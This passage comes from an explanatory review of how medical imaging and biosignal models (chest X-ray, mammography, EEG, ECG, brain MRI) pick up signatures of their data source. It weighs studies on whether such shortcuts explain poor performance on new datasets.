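They also tested other explanations for the drop in performance. If large networks were especially prone to shortcuts, a simpler model should have done better on the Spanish images. They tried AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and a logistic regression on features from a frozen network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The second approach is how people typically use a foundation model. Performance dropped at least as much with both. The definition of a positive case might also have differed, since papers tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Spanish labels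 came from laboratory tests. The team therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

Networks trained on the Spanish data performed well on held-out Spanish images but poorly on the other dataset. The Spanish data had seemed safer to train on because its positive and negative images came from the same region and one research team had published both. But the positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital in an earlier period, so the networks could still learn to tell the two collections apart.

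The problem may be smaller when images of sick and healthy people are collected in the same way. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts. In COVIDx, a popular public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, the positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. The networks found no such difference in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, because each network detects only the kind of difference it was built for.

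A test at an outside hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray beam had passed through the body, about as reliably in external data as in data from the source they were trained on. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will pass the external test. Differences in shoulder position between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images also appeared in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues therefore attribute only a minority of the networks' performance to signs of the disease.

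It is unclear whether such detectors affected any patients. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, where the three researchers worked, several hospitals installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

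### Public chest X-ray collections

Researchers now pretrain foundation models on a few very large public collections of chest X-rays. Dack and Dai tested how easily networks can tell four of them apart: NIH's archive, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from the United States, and PadChest from Spain. They sampled 100,000 frontal images from each, kept each patient's images together in either the training or the test set, and cropped the images to the lungs. They also covered the top corners, where most markers are.

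The table shows how well their best network, a ResNet50, identified the collection after different alterations. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the images assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall R (the share of the class's images that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With four equally large classes, random guessing scores about 25%.

| What the network received | F1 score |
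| --- | --- |
| Lung region with the corners covered | 99.3% |
| Only the tissue of the heart, lungs and nearby vessels | 99.0% |
| Lung region cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8% |
| Lung region shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.7% |
| Only the outlines of organs and bones | 88.6% |
| Lung region with all its pixels shuffled | 62.5% |

Shuffling every pixel destroys anatomy and texture and leaves only the distribution of brightness. Dack and Dai had already rescaled each image to the same average brightness and spread, so the finer shape of that distribution was enough for a model to score 62.5% at identifying where images came from. Shuffling whole patches keeps the texture inside each patch, and this hardly lowered the score. They conclude that models identify the source mainly from brightness and texture, and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant.

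The second part of that conclusion is doubtful, because the network could identify the collection from outlines alone, drawn as thin white lines on a black background, with an F1 score of 88.6%. The collections differ in how much of the picture the body fills, with background taking up 40% of the average CheXpert image and 30% of the average PadChest image. This difference could reflect the framing, the patients, or errors by the software that drew the outlines. Shape seems to be a usable clue, but an unnecessary one when texture is also available.

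Dack and Dai did not train any disease classifiers, so their experiment shows that networks can identify an image's source but leaves open whether a diagnosis would depend on it. They trained each network specifically to recognise the collections instead of keeping it frozen, which makes their test more sensitive than a linear probe on a general-purpose embedding.

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, used linear probes on frozen embeddings to predict where images in OpenI, a public collection of X-rays from Indiana University, had come from. The vision-language models in the study had been trained on X-rays paired with reports or with phrases made from their labels. Because OpenI has no hospital labels, the probes predicted the names of the folders in which the image files were stored, at a coarse and a fine level. They succeeded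 to some extent, but a folder might correspond to a hospital or a machine, or only to the way somebody sorted the files.

The study is therefore weak evidence that vision-language models encode which hospital an image came from, though it does show that they retain something related to how a dataset was organised. The method that reduced the probes' accuracy most also harmed the models' clinical performance most. The folders might have been correlated with something medically relevant, or the method might simply have been destructive.

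### Ten mammography datasets

Mammography datasets differ from one another even more than chest X-ray datasets do. Some hold digital images and others scanned film. Some come from screening programmes, where nearly all women are healthy, and others include only women already referred for a biopsy.

Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues assembled ten mammography datasets for *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025). Each came from a different country or group of countries, and one was their own, from a hospital in Lebanon. They computed embeddings with five frozen models and trained linear classifiers on them, some to label a scan healthy, benign or malignant, and others to grade breast density, the proportion of dense tissue, from A to D. Mammo-CLIP had learned from mammograms and their reports, MedCLIP and GLORIA from other X-rays, and CLIP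 and DINOv2 from ordinary pictures. The table gives average F1 scores for classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset, trained on one dataset and tested on the others, and trained on all the datasets together.

| Model | Diagnosis: same dataset | Diagnosis: other datasets | Diagnosis: pooled training | Density: same dataset | Density: other datasets | Density: pooled training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
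| Mammo-CLIP | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| GLORIA | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| MedCLIP | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Germani and colleagues describe the drop on other datasets as up to 50% for diagnosis, but the drop calculated from the averages is slightly larger for most models, such as 56% for Mammo-CLIP. The researchers suggest that the classifiers had overfitted to characteristics of each dataset that Mammo-CLIP's features encode, and a two-dimensional map of those features did show tight clusters by dataset.

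But each classifier was trained on only one dataset, so a link between dataset and diagnosis can't explain the drop. A classifier could still have used differences between machines or hospitals within its own dataset. The map also poorly predicts the size of the drop, since GLORIA's features showed no visible clustering by dataset but its classifiers lost 59%.

Differences in the labels probably account for much of the loss in performance. CMMD, a Chinese dataset, has 1,102 benign and 1,640 malignant scans in this study but no healthy ones, so a classifier trained on it can't learn to recognise healthy breasts in other datasets. Fewer density grades were missing from the datasets, and performance on density fell much less.

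### How pooled training can hide errors

Mammo-CLIP's average F1 score for diagnosis was 0.32 on unfamiliar datasets and 0.65 after training on all ten datasets together. These scores are not comparable. As a peer reviewer of Germani and colleagues pointed out, every dataset in the second test had also contributed to the training, so the 0.65 measures performance on new patients from familiar datasets.

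The Lebanese data show how such a test can miss an error. Of the 3,090 Lebanese scans, 1,993 were benign and 2 were malignant, and the random split put both malignant scans in the training set. A pooled classifier could learn to recognise Lebanese scans and never call them malignant. It would then miss every cancer at that hospital, but the test would not detect this because it included no Lebanese cancers. In the same pool, 60% of the CMMD scans were malignant, so a tendency to call CMMD scans malignant would raise the score on those scans. It is unknown whether the pooled classifiers did either of these things, but a good average score would not rule it out.

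The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The pooled Mammo-CLIP classifier's F1 scores had a standard deviation across datasets of 0.14 for diagnosis and 0.17 for density. A training method that gives more weight to the dataset on which the classifier performs worst cut the standard deviation for density to 0.08 and raised the average F1 from 0.59 to 0.66. The weaker datasets evidently contained usable information that ordinary pooled training had missed. The method did not help with diagnosis, perhaps because reweighting cannot make up for classes missing from a dataset.

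### Fifteen frozen models on unfamiliar datasets

Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, tested classifiers only on datasets they had not been trained on, apart from an internal comparison. They compared 15 frozen models on three tasks and trained each task's linear classifier on a single dataset:

- For BI-RADS, the scale on which radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks, they used VinDr-Mammo from Vietnam.
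- For breast density, they used EMBED from the United States.
- For cancer, they used the Australian part of a dataset from the Radiological Society of North America.

They then tested the classifiers on twelve other datasets, using only those with suitable labels for each task. The table shows the average external AUROC of seven of the models.

| Model | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
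| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mammo-FM | mammograms and clinical reports | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |
| MaMA | mammograms and text made from patient data | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| Mammo-CLIP | mammograms and reports | 0.628 | 0.852 | 0.638 |
| DINOv3 | ordinary pictures | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | ordinary pictures, then EMBED mammograms | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| RAD-DINO | general radiology images | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |
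| MAE-EMBED | EMBED mammograms | 0.523 | 0.776 | 0.526 |

Across the 15 models, the average AUROC was 0.092 lower on external data than on the training dataset for both BI-RADS and density, but 0.017 higher for cancer. The cancer result does not show that these classifiers are unaffected by a change of dataset, because the datasets defined "cancer" differently. For VinDr-Mammo, for example, Nguyen and colleagues derived the label from BI-RADS, counting categories 1 and 2 as negative and category 5 as positive. Excluding the ambiguous categories in between makes the task easier.

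Pretraining on more mammograms did not reliably help. Continuing DINOv3's pretraining on EMBED raised its external AUROC by 0.005 for density, the task whose classifier was also trained on EMBED, but lowered it by 0.034 for BI-RADS and 0.051 for cancer. One possible reason is that a model pretrained on a single collection learns the features that vary within it, which may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. The two best models were both trained on images and text, but GLAM, another model trained on mammograms and text, scored below DINOv3 on BI-RADS and cancer.

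Results again varied by dataset. Mammo-FM's average lead over MaMA on BI-RADS came mainly from two datasets with unusual images, one of scanned film and one of scans made with a contrast agent. The two models performed similarly on the other three.

Nguyen and colleagues also mapped the embeddings of EMBED and VinDr-Mammo images from five of the models. The dataset was visible in all five maps, including those of Mammo-FM and MaMA, so a model can keep clear traces of the source and still be among the best on unfamiliar data. The training design made this outcome more likely, because each classifier was again trained on only one dataset.

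### Adding cancers from other countries

Screening programmes find few cancers, so a developer may be tempted to add cases from a second dataset that contains only disease. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this with 5,997 exams from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, of which 149 were suspicious. They froze Mammo-CLIP's image encoder and trained a linear classifier to tell suspicious exams from normal ones. They then repeated the training with abnormal cases added from CMMD, from CBIS-DDSM (a set of scanned film images from the United States), or from both. All the normal exams and the test set still came from Newfoundland.

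The team preprocessed every image identically. They rescaled its brightness to run from 0 to 1, cropped it to the breast, blacked out the background and any labels or markers, and flipped right breasts to face the same way as left ones.

| Training data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| With CMMD cases | 0.644 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
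| With CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| With both | 0.620 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Sensitivity is the share of suspicious images that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of normal images that it labels normal. With both external datasets, the classifier missed 47% of the suspicious images instead of 34%. The losses were statistically significant, but Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues warn that their test treats the four views in each exam as independent, which makes the p-values too low. Only about 30 of the 149 exams in the test set were suspicious.

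A separate classifier, trained on the same frozen features, could tell the three datasets apart with an AUROC of 0.9998. This makes the added data dangerous, because dataset and label almost coincide in the enlarged training set. Every CMMD image is abnormal, so all of them count as suspicious. The training set had about 104 suspicious and about 4,100 normal Newfoundland exams. If the same 70% share of CMMD's 1,775 patients were added, Cramér's V between dataset and label would be about 0.95. Each training batch of 80 images contained 20 positive ones, and most of these would have come from China. A classifier can label them correctly by recognising the Chinese equipment, so learning the faint signs of an early tumour would do little to improve its performance in training. Adding normal Chinese mammograms would have weakened the link between dataset and label, but CMMD has none.

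Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the additional cases shifted the classifier towards detecting the source of an image, but one of their results is hard to reconcile with this. They also tested the classifiers on sets that mixed external cancers with suspicious and normal exams from Newfoundland. A classifier that relied on the source should have done well on these sets, since it could have ranked every external cancer above every normal exam. If a fifth of CMMD's patients were in the test set, they would have outnumbered the suspicious Newfoundland exams by about twelve to one, and recognising the dataset alone would have given an AUROC above 0.9. The actual AUROCs were 0.653 with CMMD, 0.651 with CBIS-DDSM and 0.648 with both.

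So the classifiers apparently made little use of an available shortcut. Another explanation for the losses is that the external cancers are a different kind of case. CMMD and CBIS-DDSM consist largely of clearly visible lesions, whereas screening exams contain subtle ones, and a classifier trained mostly on obvious tumours may learn the wrong signs. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding cancers and normal exams from the same external source in equal proportions. If the external cancers still lowered performance in Newfoundland, the link between dataset and label could not be the reason.

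## What has been found in EEG and ECG recordings?

Networks can identify the source of EEG and ECG recordings very accurately, even though these recordings have no stains or corner markers. Testing whether a classifier uses the source is easier with EEG, because researchers can use a computer to convert a recording from one laboratory's convention to another's. This changes some of the features that identify the source but leaves the patient's brain activity the same.

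### What marks a signal with its source

Each EEG channel measures the difference between the voltage at a scalp electrode and the voltage at a reference. Some laboratories use a single electrode as the reference, such as Cz at the top of the head. Others use the average of all n electrodes, so that channel i records

xᵢ = vᵢ − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Average and Cz references each leave an exact trace in an EEG recording. With an average reference, the channels add up to zero at every moment, and with a Cz reference, the Cz channel is flat.

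The sampling rate also leaves a trace. A recording sampled 100 times a second contains nothing above 50 hertz, and later converting it to 200 samples a second does not restore the missing frequencies. Laboratories filter out frequencies at different cut-offs, and amplifiers add their own noise. Electrode layouts range from the 19 scalp electrodes of CAUEEG, the Korean collection described earlier, to the 128 of BrainLat, a Latin American one. Recording length matters because researchers often average the embeddings of many short segments, and an average over more segments varies less. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) also lists details that many datasets do not document, such as the amplifier's software, how well the electrodes made contact and how artefacts were removed.

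Patients also differ between sources in ways that the signal can reveal. In CAUEEG, people with dementia were 77 years old on average and people without cognitive problems were 65, so a model that detects the effects of age on the EEG could use them to help predict both the diagnosis and the type of clinic.

### Telling EEG datasets apart

As described earlier, Zare's probes separated CAUEEG from ds004504, a Greek dementia dataset, with an AUROC of 1.000 for all five models (REVE, BIOT, CBraMod, EEGMamba and LaBraM). CAUEEG supplied 1,187 recordings and ds004504 only 88, so Zare repeated the test ten times with 88 from each. The AUROC remained 1.000, as it did when Zare reduced each embedding to the 50 directions in which recordings varied most. The difference between the datasets is therefore not confined to minor details of the embeddings.

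A companion study, *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* (Zare, 2026), found balanced accuracies of 0.977 to 1.000 for the same pair of datasets, using the BENDR model instead of EEGMamba. It shares data and some embeddings with the first study, so it does not independently confirm the result.

In the repeated test of REVE mentioned earlier, Zare kept only frequencies from 0.5 to 40 hertz in both datasets and rescaled every four-second segment to make the inputs more similar. The AUROC was still 0.999.

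Filter traces above 40 hertz therefore cannot be the only explanation, and other differences in processing could also contribute. The ds004504 recordings had an average reference and had been processed to remove artefacts such as eye blinks. The CAUEEG recordings had neither, and Zare does not mention equalising these differences in the repeated test. Filtering and rescaling do not erase the trace of an average reference, because one channel can still be calculated from the others.

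The companion study shows why a difference between datasets should not be taken for a difference between sites. It used a handcrafted measure of how the strength of the brain's alpha rhythm fluctuates over time. This measure, computed at 19 electrodes, separated BrainLat from CAUEEG with a balanced accuracy of 0.715, but did not separate BrainLat's Argentine recordings from its Chilean ones (0.456, where chance is 0.5). The test included only 79 people from BrainLat, so it could have missed a small site difference, and Zare did not repeat it on the foundation models' embeddings.

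### Dementia in the Korean recordings

Zare also tested how well the frozen models support diagnosis, using them to classify CAUEEG recordings as normal, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Zare compared them with simple features, such as the share of the signal's power in each frequency band. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three classes, using the best of three standard classifiers for each row.

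| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Simple features | 0.734 |
| BIOT | 0.677 |
| CBraMod | 0.669 |
| REVE | 0.568 |
| EEGMamba | 0.537 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 |

Some patients may have had recordings in both the training and test sets. Zare used a list published with the dataset to remove such overlaps from one test set, leaving 172 recordings. On these, simple features still did better than REVE, scoring 0.717 to REVE's 0.565.

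In a separate control, Zare replaced REVE's weights with random ones. The untrained network scored 0.667 and the pretrained one 0.570, and the gap was 9 to 10 percentage points in each of three repeats. Pretraining apparently made the embeddings less useful on this task.

A source shortcut cannot explain these poor scores, because each classifier was trained and tested on recordings from the same Seoul hospital. The signals' scale may be part of the explanation. Zare had left the Korean signals in volts, and EEG voltages are only some hundred-thousandths of a volt, so networks pretrained on signals of a standard scale could work badly on them. Consistent with this, REVE reached 0.707 in another of Zare's experiments, after light retraining on Western recordings and with the Korean signals in microvolts. It reached 0.704 when the Western training labels were scrambled, so correct labels can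 hardly have caused the improvement. However, the classifier settings also changed between these experiments, and the untrained REVE did better than the pretrained one on the signals in volts. Simple features are less exposed to this problem because most of them do not depend on the signal's scale.

### Detecting seizures

The pretrained REVE did better at detecting seizures in CHB-MIT, which contains recordings from 23 young epilepsy patients at Boston Children's Hospital. The classifier had to distinguish four-second segments recorded during a seizure from other segments, in patients who were not in its training set. Both kinds of segment came from the same recordings, so the classifier could not use the hospital or device to tell them apart.

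REVE reached an AUROC of 0.793, against 0.700 for simple features. The strongest competitor, a set of decision trees using more elaborate handcrafted features, reached 0.739. REVE's lead of 0.054 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.004 to 0.112, so the study does not establish that REVE is better. Zare chose this competitor after seeing the results, which makes the comparison harder for REVE. However, rescaling every segment had removed the signal's amplitude, which often rises during a seizure and which a handcrafted detector could have used. BIOT scored higher than REVE, at 0.875, but its developers had used CHB-MIT in pretraining.

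Comparing pretrained and untrained networks across Zare's tasks shows how much the value of pretraining varies:

| Task | Model | Pretrained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seizure or not | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 |
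| Normal, mild impairment or dementia (Korean) | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 |

Pretraining greatly improved REVE's ability to tell the two dementias apart, but REVE still did not clearly outperform simple features, which scored 0.671. The comparison included only 59 patients, so the confidence interval for the difference is wide, from −3 to 23 percentage points.

### Changing the reference but not the patient

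None of Zare's experiments tested whether a diagnostic classifier uses the source. Mussabayeva and colleagues tested this on NMT, a collection of normal and abnormal EEGs. They made three versions of every recording, using the average of all electrodes, Cz, or linked ear electrodes as the reference. The patient and the brain activity are identical in all three.

Frozen foundation models preserve this difference. A linear probe identified the reference with 80% accuracy from CBraMod's embeddings, 74% from LaBraM's and 53% from BIOT's, compared with 33% by chance. Only the reference changed, so it must have caused the differences the probe detected.

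To test for use, the team trained small EEG networks of their own and fitted two linear classifiers to each network's frozen embeddings. For one classifier, a chosen reference appeared in 60% of the abnormal training examples but only about 7% of the normal ones. For the other, the control, reference and diagnosis were unrelated. They then tested both classifiers on the same 185 recordings, changing only the weight given to each combination of reference and diagnosis. In the aligned test the weights reproduced the biased training pattern, and in the reversed test they inverted it. Each classifier's loss is

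D = AUROC in the aligned test − AUROC in the reversed test

and the measure of reliance on the source is the extra loss of the classifier trained on biased data:

G = D(biased) − D(control)

For one of the two types of network tested, the biased classifier's AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.611, while the control scored 0.774 in both tests, so G was about 0.22. G was 0.20 for the other type. Switching a recording's reference changed the biased classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control.

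This is strong evidence that the classifier used information about where the data came from, because neither the recordings nor the embeddings changed between the tests. The result applies when the correlation is strong, and the team created that correlation on purpose, so the tests don't measure how often real EEG datasets contain one like it.

### Dataset and diagnosis in ECG embeddings

Standard hospital ECGs use the same 12 leads, or views of the heart, nearly everywhere, so the layout reveals less about the source than it does in EEG. The dataset can still dominate the embeddings. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (Filice, De Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared six frozen ECG models on public datasets from Europe, the United States, Brazil and China. It measured how well each recording's ten nearest neighbours matched its diagnosis and its dataset. One task covered conduction disturbances, in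 which the heart's electrical signal is delayed or blocked, and the other covered atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The chance levels in the last row assume equal numbers of recordings in each group.

| Model | Conduction: same diagnosis | Conduction: same dataset | Fibrillation: same diagnosis | Fibrillation: same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECGFounder | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
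| ECG-FM | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| HuBERT-ECG small | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| HuBERT-ECG base | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| HuBERT-ECG large | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Filice and colleagues conclude that ECGFounder and ECG-FM separate diagnoses more than datasets, while HuBERT-ECG and ECG-JEPA separate datasets more than diagnoses. Their results for atrial fibrillation support this. For conduction disturbances, however, ECG-FM's embeddings match the dataset more than the diagnosis. ECGFounder's embeddings match the diagnosis more, but not after the correction for chance used earlier for probes, which gives 0.58 for diagnosis and 0.61 for dataset. When the embeddings are clustered without labels, the clusters still match diagnosis more than dataset for ECGFounder (0.24 against 0.03), but not for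 ECG-FM (0.23 against 0.31).

ECGFounder was pretrained to predict diagnoses, which probably helps to explain why its embeddings follow them. ECG-FM did nearly as well with self-supervised training, so diagnostic labels are not essential. The result for ECG-JEPA is more surprising, because its training aims to discard noisy detail by having the network predict the embeddings of hidden parts of the ECG instead of the raw signal. But the traces of a filter or an amplifier are as predictable here as scanner noise is in masked autoencoding, so the training doesn't push the network to discard them.

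Some models were pretrained on parts of these datasets, and each used its own preprocessing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The models with the strongest dataset structure were also generally worse at diagnosis. But their classifiers were each trained and tested within a single dataset, so a weak clinical signal is a more likely cause than confusion between datasets.

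### When pooling ECG cohorts causes bias

Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff (2026, *Biomedical Signal Processing and Control*) trained a network to identify the origin of 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network named the right cohort for 93.4% of recordings, but its F1 score, which is less affected by unequal cohort sizes, was 77.1%. The gap suggests that it did worse on the smaller cohorts. The researchers could not attribute its success to the ECG device, the software, or the patients' age, sex or other illnesses.

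They then trained networks to predict sex, which is easy from an ECG, or diabetes, which is hard. Pooling the cohorts caused bias only when the outcome was both hard to predict and unevenly distributed between cohorts.

Bayes' rule explains why both conditions matter. Suppose 10% of people in one cohort have a disease and 2% in another. If an ECG shows features a thousand times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, the probability of disease is 99% in the first cohort and 95% in the second, so the classifier should predict the disease in both. If the features are only three times as common, the probabilities are 25% and 6%. In that case, the cohort strongly affects how the classifier ranks patients.

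Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues recommend measuring the strength of the confounding with a baseline model trained only to separate the cohorts, and they report that this strength can be used to estimate unbiased results. In the invented example, with cohorts of equal size, knowing only the cohort gives an AUROC of 0.68, so a pooled classifier that scores 0.70 would barely improve on that. A random test set would not reveal this problem. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) reports that ordinary cross-validation overestimates how well ECG classifiers perform on data from new sources.

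### Device and diagnosis in one ECG collection

Mussabayeva and colleagues also applied their test for use to a correlation they had not created, between the recording device and whether an ECG was normal. PTB-XL, the European dataset in the ECG benchmark, includes 8,888 recordings made with two devices at one site. On one device, 82% of the ECGs were normal, compared with 29% on the other. They trained classifiers to distinguish normal from abnormal ECGs using the embeddings of two frozen models, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, the latter of which uses only one of the 12 leads.

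| | ECGFounder | CLEF-Small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for identifying the device, within each diagnosis | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Biased classifier, aligned test | 0.943 | 0.903 |
| Biased classifier, reversed test | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Control, aligned test | 0.936 | 0.884 |
| Control, reversed test | 0.895 | 0.831 |
| Reliance on the source (G) | 0.023 | 0.060 |

Both classifiers used information associated with the device. The device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's embeddings, but the classifier built on CLEF-Small relied on device information more than twice as much. Ranking the models by how well a probe could identify the device would therefore have given the wrong order for how much their classifiers relied on it. CLEF-Small also predicted the diagnosis less accurately, which fits the Danish finding that classifiers use information about the source when the outcome is hard to predict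 from the recording.

The test does not find reliance everywhere. G was 0.00007 for ECGFounder on two devices at another site, where diagnosis was almost unrelated to the device.

The device label reflects more than the hardware, because the machines were used in different years and for different patients. A classifier given only age, sex and the year of recording had a G of 0.061, about the same as CLEF-Small's. When the team kept only ECGs from the 1990s, G fell to 0.014 for ECGFounder and 0.050 for CLEF-Small. It fell further, to 0.002 and 0.006 respectively, among ECGs whose diagnosis a person had checked. So part of the original effect may come from how the labels were made, though some combinations of device and diagnosis in that smaller test had as few as seven ECGs.

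## Does source information explain why models fail on new datasets?

Embeddings usually reveal where a recording came from, and classifiers built on them usually lose accuracy on new datasets. In October 2026 Luu and Tuchinov used brain MRI to test whether the first causes the second. They found that how easily the source could be read from the embeddings did not explain which models failed. Their results suggest that models fail because the embeddings represent the same property differently in different datasets.

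### Where the inference comes from

The inference has a basis in theory. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, give a limit on how badly a classifier can do on data unlike its training data. For a classifier trained at one hospital and used at another, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

error at new hospital ≤ error at training hospital + d/2 + λ

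Here d is the distance between the two hospitals' data, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the same type can reach on both. Blitzer and colleagues estimated this distance by training a linear classifier to tell two datasets apart, which is what a source probe does. They tested this on product reviews, predicting whether a clothing review was positive. Classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews, which were easy to tell from clothing reviews, made more errors than those trained on kitchen appliance reviews, which were harder to tell from clothing reviews.

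However, this is an upper limit, so a large distance does not mean that the model will fail. If a linear classifier can identify the hospital with 99% balanced accuracy, d/2 is at least 0.98. The upper limit on the error rate at the new hospital is then at least 98%, which rules out almost nothing. The limit is similarly uninformative for most of the embeddings described so far.

Features can contain information about where an image came from and still work on images from elsewhere. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) pretrained a network on unlabelled pictures in two styles, such as photographs and sketches, then trained a classifier on labelled pictures in one style and tested it on the other. The styles were easier to tell apart in these features than in features from a method designed to hide the style (8% error against 14%), yet accuracy on the new style was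 almost the same (44.9% against 45.8%). The weights for recognising objects were nearly at right angles to the weights for recognising style, with an average cosine below 0.02. This is close to the case described earlier, in which w · Δ is zero and a change of source leaves the diagnosis unchanged. However, the network had already seen unlabelled pictures in the new style, while a medical model has often seen nothing from the new hospital.

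Removing source information can also make a model fail. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example, adapted here to hospitals. At one hospital a measurement runs from −1 to 0, and patients above −0.5 are sick. At another it runs from 1 to 2, and patients below 1.5 are sick. The rule "sick between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for every patient. Adding 1 to every value at the first hospital and subtracting 1 at the second spreads both sets of values evenly from 0 to 1, so the measurement no longer reveals the hospital. But the sick patients are now in the upper half at the first hospital and the lower half at the second, so any rule's error rates at the two hospitals add up to 100%.

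*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes linear separability from linear transferability. Suppose an embedding puts Brittany dogs, bulldogs, Persian cats and tabby cats in four distinct clusters. Linear separability means that a linear classifier can tell Brittanys from Persians, and another can tell bulldogs from tabbies. Linear transferability also requires the classifier trained on Brittanys and Persians to classify bulldogs and tabbies correctly, so the second pair of clusters has to lie in roughly the same arrangement as the first.

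### Sequence and source in 17 brain MRI datasets

Luu and Tuchinov used 4,167 scans from 17 datasets, with at most about 300 from each. The datasets cover brain tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative disease and healthy people. They used the MRI sequence as the label, which is the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. Diagnosis was unsuitable because most datasets cover a single condition. The four sequences were T1, T2, T1c and FLAIR. The fluid around the brain is dark in a T1 image and bright in a T2 image. T1c is a T1 image taken after an injection of contrast agent, and FLAIR resembles T2 but suppresses the fluid signal.

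They trained a linear probe to classify the sequence on 16 datasets, tested it on the seventeenth, and repeated this with each dataset as the test set. The table compares these results with results from probes trained and tested within one dataset. All figures are balanced accuracies, and the last two columns are averages over the ten datasets that contain more than one sequence.

| Representation | Pretraining | Source dataset | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, new dataset |
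| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 handcrafted numbers | none | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained convolutional network | none | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| MedicalNet | outlining structures in MRI and CT | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR | CT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC | brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM | brain MRI with artificial variations | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 3DINO | MRI, CT and PET of many organs | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
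| SAM-Med3D | outlining structures in CT and MRI of many organs | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Always answering "T1" would score about 0.30 on the new datasets, so the weaker representations kept only part of their within-dataset performance. Within each dataset, a probe could identify the sequence from every representation, so missing information cannot explain the drop.

Across the eight representations in the table, those with more readable source information tended to transfer somewhat better, whereas the usual inference is that they should transfer worse. The rank correlation between the two scores is about +0.4, judging from the rounded figures. 3DINO had the highest score for both source and transfer. A copy of 3DINO with random weights had the least readable source (0.79) and scored only 0.50 on new datasets.

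This comparison can't show how a model would behave if its representations didn't reveal the data source, because it included only a few representations and all of them did. The blood-cell study and Zare's EEG comparison have the same weakness. The best mammography models that Nguyen and colleagues tested had visible dataset structure and transferred well, as did 3DINO.

Counting neighbours gave somewhat different results. For MedicalNet, 86% of a scan's ten nearest neighbours came from the same dataset and 77% showed the same sequence. 3DINO was the only model whose neighbours matched on sequence at least as often as on dataset (89% against 87%). Transfer may therefore depend more on how strongly the source organises the embedding than on whether a probe can detect the source. However, SAM-Med3D transferred almost as well as 3DINO even though its neighbours matched more often on dataset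 than on sequence.

### A shift or a change of direction

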